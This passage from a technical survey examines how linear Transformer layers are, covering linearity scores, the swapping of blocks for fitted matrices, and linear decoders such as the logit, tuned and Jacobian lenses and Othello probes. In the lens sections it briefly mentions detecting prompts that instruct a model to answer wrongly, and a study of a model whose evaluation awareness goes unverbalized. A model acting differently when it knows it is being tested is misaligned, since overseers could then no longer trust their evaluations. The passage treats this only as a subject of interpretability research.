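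Chollet's vector programs need none of these extremes. A model could store thousands of functions that are far from linear and still stay well within TC⁰. The theorems don't establish whether trained models do this, because the same architecture can also be linear. If the output matrices of all blocks are zero, each layer passes its input on unchanged and the whole stack is exactly linear, and if the matrices are small, the stack is nearly linear.

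The construction in Yun and colleagues' proof depends on attention weights that vary with the input, but their experiment shows that a trained model can do nearly as well without them. They trained versions of BERT, a 12-layer Transformer that predicts hidden words, that replaced attention with a fixed linear map over the positions and kept the nonlinear feed-forward blocks. The standard model predicted 63% of the hidden words correctly, and the version with fixed maps predicted 59%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 78.2% and 72.3%. Input-dependent attention thus improved accuracy by four to six percentage points. A model that averaged all positions equally predicted only 28% of the hidden words, so the choice of positions matters a great deal, even when it is the same for every text. Because the modified models were trained without attention from the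 start, their scores do not measure how nonlinear attention becomes in a model that has it.

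## Measuring how linear a trained layer is

Researchers mainly measure how linear a trained layer is by fitting a matrix that predicts its outputs from its inputs, then either measuring the fit or replacing the layer with the matrix and checking how much worse the model becomes. Scores for whole hidden states are near 1 because each layer passes most of its input on unchanged. Scores for what the layers add vary more. In three small models, the best linear map explains between 22% and 99.6% of the variance in a feed-forward block's output. Replacing one block with a matrix often makes the model only slightly worse, but replacing many usually makes it much worse.

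### Why successive layers score 0.99

Razzhigaev and colleagues put the hidden states of n tokens before and after a layer into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per token. They subtract each column's mean and divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With X̃ and Ỹ for the results, the linearity score is

score = 1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²,

where A may be any d × d matrix and d is the length of a hidden state. This is the R² of an ordinary linear regression, the share of the variance in Y that the best linear map explains. A score of 0 means that no linear map does better than always predicting the mean. All the models tested scored close to 1, and the paper gives 0.99 as its headline figure.

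Most of that figure comes from the residual stream, which a linear map can copy perfectly. Suppose the update is one tenth as long as the stream, orthogonal to it, and impossible to predict from it. If the stream has variance 1, the update has variance 0.01 and the new stream has variance 1.01. The best linear map is then the identity, which misses only the update and scores 1 − 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99, even though a linear map predicting the update alone would score 0.

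The two scores are linked for any layer. If a matrix A predicts the update from x, then I + A predicts the new state with exactly the same error, and only the variance in the denominator changes. Therefore

1 − stream score = (1 − update score) × (variance of update ÷ variance of new stream).

The table applies this to updates of different lengths, again orthogonal to the stream.

| Length of update relative to stream | Stream score if the update scores 0 | Stream score if the update scores 0.5 |
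|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 1/5 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| 1/2 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer's contribution is very small compared with the residual stream, which helps explain why the fit gets much worse when they subtract the previous layer's states. The 0.99 fit is therefore mainly evidence that a layer changes its input little, and only weak evidence about how the layer computes that change.

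The score also needs many more tokens than dimensions, because the formula fits and tests the map on the same data. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to two models built on Mistral 7B that take both images and text, and reported almost perfect linearity even for the updates. Its text scores use 1,563 tokens, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers. With fewer tokens than dimensions, some matrix will almost always map the inputs exactly onto the outputs, whatever the layer does. The study had enough image tokens (21,964), but its formula for updates does not divide by the size of the update, so it would give a matrix of zeros a score of 0.99 in the example above. The study therefore adds little to the original finding.

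### Changes during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average linearity score fell gradually during pretraining in every model they examined that had public checkpoints. They included the residual stream in the measurement, so the fall could mean that the layers' updates became less linear or just larger.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, give cleaner evidence from a much simpler network. They derived formulas that compute the best linear approximation of a feed-forward network directly from its weights, provided that the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of several, and extended the method to quadratic approximations. They then followed a classifier of handwritten digits with one hidden layer. From somewhere between 500 and 1,000 training steps until about step 4,000, the linear approximation became much worse while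 the quadratic one hardly changed. The quadratic one still explained over 95% of the variance at the end. This fits the idea that networks learn simple functions first, but nobody should assume that a language model follows the same schedule. (When Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, report that linearity increases with training, they mean that a token's path through the layers becomes straighter, which is a different property.)

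Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on three language-understanding tasks and on reward modelling (predicting which of two responses people prefer). The score rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.382. They present this as a reversal of the pretraining trend, but in the fine-tuning experiments they measured the updates without the residual stream, so the two trends concern different quantities.

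They also trained models of 150 and 650 million parameters with a regulariser, an extra penalty that pulls the hidden states of successive layers towards the same direction:

penalty = λ · sum over layers of (1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)).

With this penalty, the linearity score measured without the residual stream went down, although one might expect the layers to become more linear. This can happen because the penalty discourages large changes of direction between layers but does not restrict how the model computes the changes it still makes. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that the model compensates for the smaller differences between layers with stronger nonlinear processing.

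Average scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller one. GPT-4 also rated the models' stories higher, with the larger model's score rising from 5.39 to 6.08. Within SuperGLUE, the larger model improved by nine points on BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, but got slightly worse on two other measures and stayed near 50% on some tasks with two possible answers. The penalty changes more than linearity, so the experiment does not show that lower linearity caused the improvement.

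### Fitting the feed-forward block alone

Whipp left the residual stream out from the start by comparing the vector x that enters a feed-forward block with the vector y that leaves it. The best affine map y ≈ Wx + b has an exact solution,

W = C_yx C_xx⁻¹ and b = mean(y) − W·mean(x),

where C_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs and C_yx the covariance between outputs and inputs. Whipp computed it from about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per block, holding back a fifth of them to measure R². This held-out R² is the block's linear recoverability. The three models each have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

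| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity follows no common pattern over depth, and a nearly linear block can sit next to a strongly nonlinear one. The profiles are stable across texts, though. On *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, Whipp measured profiles that had a correlation of 0.95 or higher with the original ones.

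Whipp concludes that linear recoverability is "learned, not architectural", because GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function but very different profiles. This rules out the activation function as the explanation, but the two architectures differ in other ways. Pythia feeds the same input to attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs them one after the other, and they also encode positions differently. A stricter test would compare models that differ only in their random starting weights or their training data.

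Fitting the linear map by gradient descent, rather than solving for it exactly, can make a very linear layer look strongly nonlinear if training stops too early. When Whipp used gradient descent on layer 1 of GPT-2, one of the model's most linear blocks, the map reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact map scores 0.95. Training was slow because the problem is badly conditioned, with the largest variance among input directions about 30 million times the smallest. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, and these are far too small to make progress in the flattest ones, so it would have needed about 50,000 steps.

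The same doubt applies to an earlier study of BERT, *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), which trained its linear maps for three passes over the data. The study scored each map by the average cosine similarity γ between its predictions and the true outputs. BERT's vectors point in roughly similar directions, so even a poor prediction can have a high cosine. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this with (γ − c)/(1 − c), where c is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. The feed-forward blocks scored as more linear near the input and output than in the middle. Llama-160m shows roughly the same U shape, but Pythia-160m does not. BERT's blocks may be more linear than these scores suggest, and the difference may vary by layer.

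Adding a few products of input features to the linear map usually improves the fit very little. Products are the simplest kind of interaction between features, and Llama-160m's feed-forward blocks explicitly multiply two vectors together. Whipp kept the best linear map fixed and trained an additional bilinear term, built from 16 products of pairs of linear combinations of the input. The median gain in R² over the 36 blocks was below 0.01, and the largest was 0.13. The more nonlinear blocks did not gain more (the correlation was 0.004). What the linear map misses must therefore be more complicated than a few products, such as higher-order interactions or many small ones. For the digit classifier, a full quadratic function was nearly enough. The difference may be due to the language models or to the limit of 16 products.

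### What a high R² can conceal

In GPT-2's layer 2, one output direction accounts for most of the variance and therefore largely determines R². A linear map that uses only that direction achieves at least 90% of the full map's R² of 0.996, but the median coordinate has an R² of just 0.16. Pythia-160m's layer 0 has a lower overall R², 0.92, but its median coordinate reaches 0.89, and the map needs 376 directions to achieve 90% of its full R². Whipp therefore recommends reporting the median coordinate's R² alongside the overall R².

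A matrix that fits a layer's outputs well may also be a poor description of how the layer responds to changes in its input. Suppose x is always −1 or 1, and a layer computes x³. On these inputs x³ equals x, so a line with slope 1 fits perfectly and R² is 1. But the slope of x³ at both points is 3, so a small change to the input has three times the effect that the fitted line predicts. The fitted slope always equals the average local slope if the inputs are normally distributed, but hidden states are not. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared the best linear predictor of layer updates with their average local slope, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.44 on real hidden states, against 0.98 on artificial, normally distributed states with the same mean and covariance. A high R² is therefore not enough to justify treating a fitted matrix as a mechanism or using it to predict the effect of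 an intervention.

### Swapping one block for a matrix

Replacing the layer with the fitted matrix tests whether the model's predictions depend on the part of the layer's output that the matrix gets wrong, which R² does not measure. Researchers usually measure the effect with perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, where a token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

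Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced feed-forward blocks one at a time in six models, with matrices fitted on 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Cheapest swap | Most expensive swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | Layer 8: +1.6% | Layer 23: +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | Layer 5: +0.38% | Layer 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | Layer 5: +8.6% | Layer 2: +117.9% |
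| Pythia-410M | 405 million | Layer 12: +3.1% | Layer 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | Layer 6: +7.4% | Layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | Layer 10: +1.9% | Layer 0: +513% |

The row for GPT-2 Medium leaves out layer 0, where Balogh calls the damage catastrophic. For each of the three smaller Pythia models, the table covers only five or six layers. GPT-2 Large is the most striking case, since replacing any one of its 36 feed-forward blocks degrades performance by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades performance by less than 4%, but layer 0 is indispensable.

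Balogh and Whipp both tested Pythia-160M, and their results only partly agree. Both found that the swap raises perplexity by more than 50 points for layer 2. For layer 0, Whipp reports an increase of 52 points, while Balogh reports 16.9%, or about 8 points. They used different text samples and fitting procedures, and the measured increase evidently depends on such choices.

Even if replacing a block with a matrix for every token would raise the loss substantially, the matrix may be an adequate replacement for most tokens. Balogh recorded how much each token's loss changed when the matrix replaced the block, and trained a simple classifier, or gate, to predict from the block's input whether the change would be small. The model then used the matrix where the gate predicted a small change and the original block elsewhere. In the GPT-2 models, the matrix processed 25% to 56% of positions, and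 perplexity rose by less than 1%. At four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity fell slightly, by at most 0.1%.

Given one position where the matrix is safe to use and one where it isn't, the gate ranks them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still succeeds because most positions barely need the nonlinearity. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using the matrix raises the loss by a median of 0.003, but by 0.45 or more at the worst 5% of positions. If replacing a block everywhere makes the model 2% worse, replacing it at a random 40% of positions should make it roughly 0.8% worse, so a total below 1% is weak evidence that the gate chooses positions well. The small improvements at a few layers are better evidence that it does something useful.

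Balogh first thought that the gate separated function words such as "the" from content words. If particular words needed the nonlinear computation, a list of them would be enough to decide when to use it. For layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh listed the 221 tokens whose average loss rose by more than 0.05 when the matrix replaced the original block. On other Wikipedia articles, only 31.5% of the listed tokens that occurred often enough still met this criterion, and for 26.8% the matrix was now better than the block. The correlation between a token's need for the nonlinear computation on the two sets of articles was 0.04, and on fiction it was −0.06. Thirteen properties of tokens, including frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in this need.

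Some of this instability is probably noise. A token needed only ten occurrences to get on the list, and the distribution is so skewed that one or two bad cases can determine an average. Word lists still fail as a practical rule. Balogh's further claim that context is the deciding factor is less well supported. In layer 12, a gate given only the contextual part of the input ranked 57.5% of pairs correctly, against 56.8% for one given only the token's embedding, so neither predicts much.

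### Why fit and damage disagree

One would expect a block with a high R² to be cheap to replace. Whipp found clear exceptions in both directions.

| Block | R² of the linear map | Perplexity before the swap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 41 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 64 | 2.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two blocks | 0.04 to 0.07 | 20 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

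R² measures the approximation error relative to the block's own output. How much that error harms the model's predictions depends on how large the output is compared with the residual stream, and on how later layers use the directions in which the error falls. A poor approximation of a block that adds little to the stream can do little harm, but an error in layer 0 passes through every later layer. When Whipp added the bilinear term to the map for llama-160m's layer 0, R² rose by only 0.002, yet the increase in perplexity shrank from 76 points to 43, so that small share of the variance evidently mattered to the model's predictions.

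Real models can depend on directions with little variance, as the toy model with 100 coordinates does. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's hidden states between layers 3 and 8 onto only the directions in which they vary the most. Perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441 when the projection kept 95% of the variance, to 524 when it kept 99%, and to 145 even when it kept 99.9%.

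Errors are more informative when compared across tokens within the same layer. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fitted a separate simple map around each hidden state, using the states nearest to it, and then let the model continue from the map's prediction. In four Pythia models, tokens with larger errors tended to have larger changes in output probabilities, with average rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. In the small model DistilGPT2, the correlation was only 0.32. These results suggest that simple maps often fail where the layer's computation matters to the model's output. They do not support describing the layer with a single fixed matrix, because the maps differ from one region to another.

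Average perplexity can hide the places where a linear replacement fails. Suppose replacing a layer with a linear map leaves the loss unchanged on 99% of tokens and raises it by 3 on the remaining 1%. On those tokens, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of e³, or about 20. But the average loss rises by only 0.03, so perplexity goes up by 3%, less than it does when the worst layer in GPT-2 Large is replaced. If those tokens are the answers to arithmetic problems, the model may have lost an ability with little change in its average perplexity. This is a realistic worry because Razzhigaev and colleagues found that some layers of OPT-1.3B have a long tail of tokens on which the linear map does much worse than usual. They suggest that rare features with strongly nonlinear effects cause these errors. Improvements on other tokens can hide the damage further by lowering the average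 loss.

### Why the layers do not add up

The worked example shows that layers can each be nearly linear even when their combined computation is very nonlinear. If each layer adds an unpredictable update one tenth as long as the current residual stream vector, the linearity score is 0.99 for every pair of successive layers. The score from the first hidden state to the one k layers later is 1/1.01ᵏ, which is 0.73 after 32 layers and 0.38 after 96.

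Replacing several layers of a real model with matrices causes a further problem. Each matrix is fitted to the hidden states of the intact model, so once an earlier layer has been replaced, the later matrices receive inputs unlike those used to fit them. Salfati replaced whole layers of Mistral 7B, including attention. Replacing the last of its 32 layers raised perplexity by 1.71, from about 11. After five replacements, the R² of the fits had dropped from 0.94 to 0.60, and perplexity had risen by 151.

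Feed-forward blocks alone show a milder version of the same effect. Replacing a single middle block with a linear map usually makes GPT-2 Medium about 2% worse. Replacing four together, in layers 10 to 13, makes it 17.9% worse, and replacing twelve makes it 246% worse. Even if every feed-forward block could be replaced, normalisation and the attention weights would still be nonlinear.

Attention blocks are easier to replace. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) used the same exact solution to predict an attention block's output at each position from its input at that position, without any information from other positions. They tested Mistral 7B on eight benchmarks, on which the unchanged model averages 70.2% and guessing would give about 34%. For comparison, they also tested a method that removes attention blocks or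 whole layers.

| Number changed, out of 32 | Attention replaced | Attention removed | Whole layers replaced | Whole layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 49.4 | 37.3 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 | | |

The comparison with removal is essential for interpreting these results. Eight attention blocks of Mistral 7B look linear if one considers only the 70.0, but deleting eight costs less than a point as well. The benchmarks hardly need those blocks, linear or otherwise. Only with twelve or more changes does the matrix contribute much, and by then accuracy is falling. (The two methods choose their layers by different criteria, so small differences between the columns mean little.)

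Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison for BERT's feed-forward blocks. Starting from the last layer, they replaced more and more blocks with linear maps, fine-tuned the model each time, and tested how well it judged whether one sentence follows from another. The results were about the same as when they deleted the blocks, so they attributed the blocks' whole contribution to the nonlinear part. The fine-tuning weakens this conclusion, because the remaining layers may have learned to compensate for the missing linear part. In Mistral 7B's last layer, the linear part seems to matter. Salfati found that deleting only the feed-forward block there raised perplexity by 3.05 points, more than replacing the entire layer with a linear map did.

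Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the layers with the highest linearity scores and reported that a few could be removed without much loss in performance. Replacing layers with linear ones, further trained to imitate the originals, hurt performance less than removing them. But high scores mainly go to layers that change the residual stream very little, and such layers would be easy to remove even if their updates were entirely nonlinear.

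A single linear map can also replace several consecutive layers. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaced a quarter of Llama 2 7B's layers this way and kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score without retraining. The losses varied widely between benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 41.6% to 25.2% on a test of Chinese idioms and from 71.3% to 59.4% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it fell by less than half a percentage point. On one of the ten benchmarks, which has three possible answers, the original model already scored 33%, about what guessing would give, so replacing layers could hardly lower its score.

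### Fine-tuning after a swap

Balogh reports that some models improved after losing part of their nonlinearity, and concludes that the nonlinear blocks in the middle of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". Replacing the feed-forward blocks of layers 10 to 13 with matrices raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 17.9%. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on similar text, perplexity was 10.2% lower than in the original model, and after further training it was 13.5% lower.

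However, the original model had not had this training. When Balogh fine-tuned it for the same amount of computation without replacing anything, its perplexity fell by 14.8%. The purely linear version was slightly worse than this control, so its improvement came from the training. Whipp found the same thing in GPT-2's layer 1. After brief fine-tuning of only the linear map or the block it replaced, perplexity improved by 6.9 points with the linear map and by 20.7 points with the original block.

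One version did beat Balogh's control. It used trained gates to mix the output of each matrix with that of the original block, and lowered perplexity by 17.3%. On average, the gates gave the linear path 64% of the weight. This suggests that the four blocks are more nonlinear than necessary, but not that removing all their nonlinearity would improve the model. The result comes from one experiment on one model, and the gated version's perplexity on fiction was 19.7% higher than the original model's.

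### Larger and newer models

Nobody seems to have published block-by-block measurements of this kind for a large, current language model. Whipp's full survey stops at about 160 million parameters and Balogh's at 2.8 billion. The largest model with published R² values for its updates appears to be Mistral 7B, from 2023. Salfati reports 0.17 for its first layer, 0.45 for layer 5, 0.58 for layer 15, 0.64 for layer 25 and 0.93 for the last. These values cover attention and the feed-forward block together, and come from only 8,192 tokens, even though each vector has 4,096 numbers. The same table gives GPT-2 values for layers 15, 25 and 31, although GPT-2 has only 12 layers, so the table's figures need independent confirmation.

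Erdogan and colleagues replaced 12 attention blocks in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Trends in small models are not a reliable guide to large ones. Within the Pythia family, Balogh found that the median degradation from replacing a feed-forward block falls as models grow, but for layer 0 it went from 16.9% to 9.5%, 27.1% and then 513%. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had by far the lowest R² values in Whipp's study, but Whipp tested only two of its blocks and treats the result as only an indication.

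## Reading intermediate states with linear decoders

Real Transformer layers are too nonlinear to collapse into one exact matrix, so researchers read an intermediate hidden state by replacing the remaining layers with a simple approximate map or by training a classifier to detect a single feature. When such a linear decoder succeeds, the information it decodes is accessible at that layer, but this does not show that earlier layers computed the information linearly or that later layers use it.

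### The logit lens

The simplest decoder skips the remaining layers altogether. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist took hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 and passed them straight to the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into a probability for every token. If hₗ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, W the unembedding and norm the final normalisation, then

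logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)).

The final state is hₗ plus the updates of all later layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero. The lens assumes that hₗ already contains a draft of the prediction, in the coordinates the unembedding uses.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the lens's readings of intermediate layers were often sensible, though those from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Given a text about GPT-3 that breaks off at "an aut", earlier layers gave "oreceptor" as the best continuation and later ones gave "oregressive", which is correct. After "175", the lens showed "million" before the model's final prediction, a comma (the text continued with "billion").

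nostalgebraist also explained why the method might easily have failed. A model could rotate all its hidden states after each layer and adjust the next layer's matrices to match. It would compute exactly the same function, but the logit lens would return gibberish. Two things discourage this. The residual stream carries each state forward unchanged by default, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones.

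Real models seem to differ in how much they rotate their states. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, found little or no rotation between the layers of an image classifier. They could also make the final classifier work better on early layers by training it on every layer at once, so how well it reads those layers depends partly on training. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer Transformer on logic problems and compared its hidden states with the input vectors that mark a token's logical role. The similarity fell with depth, but much of it returned when they applied the rotation that best aligned each layer with the input. A state that a decoder fails to read may therefore contain the same information in different coordinates.

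The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. The lens is also biased toward some tokens, giving them too much probability whatever the text. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens's predictions and the model's own over many texts and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which is zero if they are identical. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the averaged final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their study. A token may therefore rise from layer to layer in the logit lens only because the bias is shrinking.

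### Two ways to fit a map

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced to solve these problems, applies an affine map to the hidden state before the logit lens:

tuned lens(hₗ) = logit lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

Each layer has its own matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ. Training starts from the identity map and adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction, while the model stays fixed. The method assumes that an affine map can predict how the skipped layers will affect the output.

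The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and much less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte. Belrose and colleagues also proposed using the lens's layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompts containing an instruction to answer wrongly, but this application is less convincing. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and on all five a standard outlier test on the middle layer's hidden states was perfect without any lens.

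Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, published a similar method at about the same time. Their linear shortcut maps the states of any layer ℓ to those of any later layer m, using the matrix A that minimises

sum over examples of ‖A·hₗ − hₘ‖².

This is the regression behind the linearity score, applied across many layers and without an offset. It assumes that one matrix can approximate all the skipped layers, even though those layers include attention and the matrix takes input from only one position. Yom Din and colleagues fitted it on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on 3,000 other sentences. They averaged R² over coordinates, so a single high-variance direction could not dominate the result. The regression had a higher R² than copying the state forward, which failed completely between most layers in BERT.

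"Jump to Conclusions" tests linear shortcuts that map intermediate states to the last layer, applying the unembedding and checking whether the top token matches the model's own. In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the shortcut's top token matched the model's in 28% to 45% of cases and was among the model's ten most likely tokens in 62% to 82%. Up to layer 44, the shortcut matched the model's top token more often than the logit lens did, by over 20 percentage points. The shortcuts can also save computation when a model stops as soon as an intermediate prediction is confident enough. With them, a 24-layer GPT-2 can skip 3.3 layers on average and still agree with the full model 95% of the time, compared with 1.4 layers without them.

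Yom Din and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and BERT "often predict the final output already in early layers", which is more than their experiment shows. Even a map applied to the token embedding could learn that "United" is often followed by "States", before the model has done any computation. More generally, a fitted map can add an inference that the model has not yet made. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne, and a middle layer holds only "France". If "France" in that layer usually goes with "Paris" in the last one, regression will learn to map the first to the second. The decoder will then output "Paris" at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

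*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies the tuned lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate step is "Mars", the lens gave "red" as its top token from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The paper also reports that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix is practically the identity. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes entirely from the vector bₗ, which is the same for every text.

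### Lenses built from average Jacobians

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different matrix, the average Jacobian. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a tiny change to each coordinate of hₗ at position t changes each coordinate of the final hidden state at the same or a later position t′. They compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂hₗ(t) over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t,

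and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is then softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)).

Jₗ is an average of derivatives over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, computed by backpropagating each coordinate of the final state through the layers. Once Jₗ is computed, each reading takes only one extra matrix multiplication.

Derivatives and regression can disagree, as they do for the layer that computes x³. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains why this difference matters for reading hidden states. Regression estimates what the final state will probably contain given the present one, so it includes concepts the model usually computes later. The derivative measures only which outputs would become more likely if the present content were slightly stronger.

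| Decoder | Vector passed to the final normalisation | How researchers obtain the map | Assumption about the skipped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | hₗ | No fitting | They leave the draft prediction in the same coordinates |
| Tuned lens | Aₗhₗ + bₗ | Match the final prediction | An affine map can predict their effect on the output |
| Linear shortcut | A·hₗ | Match a later hidden state | One matrix can predict their combined effect |
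| Jacobian lens | Jₗhₗ | Average the derivatives | A small change has similar effects in different contexts |

The J-lens makes a further approximation by multiplying the entire hidden state by Jₗ, although a derivative is accurate only for small changes, and by leaving out the constant term that a proper linear approximation would include. As one would expect, it predicts the next token poorly. Through most of the network, it agreed with the model's output even less than the logit lens did, while the tuned lens agreed best.

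Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they want to see intermediate steps rather than the answer. They built six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high each lens ranked that word. The tuned lens did worst overall. The J-lens did best on all six sets, but was only slightly better than the logit lens on two of them, including the set of questions like the one about Mars. On those questions, setting the component along the intermediate word's J-lens direction to zero changed the output about twice as much as doing the same with the other lenses' directions.

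Other researchers have obtained mixed results:

- The invited review describes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with foreign languages and misspelled words worked, while those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental errors or because the model is weaker. On multi-step factual questions, exchanging the final answer had more effect than exchanging the intermediate step.
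- *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on that much smaller model.
- *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for answers that the model Minerva-7B represented internally but did not give. In the layers where the J-lens should work best, it found them for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21.
- *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run the same layers repeatedly. One of them had to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already found the right word, though weakly.
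- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict from hidden states whether a model would produce a particular marker. Given one case with the marker and one without, Anthropic's way of reading the J-lens ranked them correctly 53% of the time (the median of four benchmarks), where guessing would give 50%. With a longer list of words to look for, the figure was 72%.

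The J-lens has one direction for each token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" has no direction of its own, and the result depends on which tokens the researcher looks for. In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the average Jacobian is too crude to read them.

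### Linear probes and Othello-GPT

A lens returns tokens, but a researcher may want to study a feature that has no token, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The usual tool is a linear probe. To build one, the researcher labels many texts with the feature's value, records the model's hidden states, and trains a classifier softmax(Wh + b) to predict the label from the hidden state h. The probe's accuracy on new texts measures how accessible the feature is to a linear classifier.

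The best-known test case is Othello-GPT, a Transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on the move lists of 20 million random legal games to predict legal next moves. The model was never shown a board, so the researchers asked whether its hidden states still represented one.

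A separate probe was trained for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Two-layer nonlinear probes predicted the board with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly, with an accuracy of 62% to 75% according to Lee and colleagues. These results seemed to show that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs of the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy.

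The two sets of labels differ by a factor that depends on whose turn it is. Let r be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then r·s is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

| Player to move | r | s | r·s | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
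| White | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

This is XOR in another notation, so no linear decoder can compute the colour from r and s, but a two-layer network can. If the model stores r along one direction, a linear probe can find it, but a linear probe for colour fails even if the model also stores s. The nonlinear probes correctly showed that the information was present, but part of the nonlinearity came from the probes themselves.

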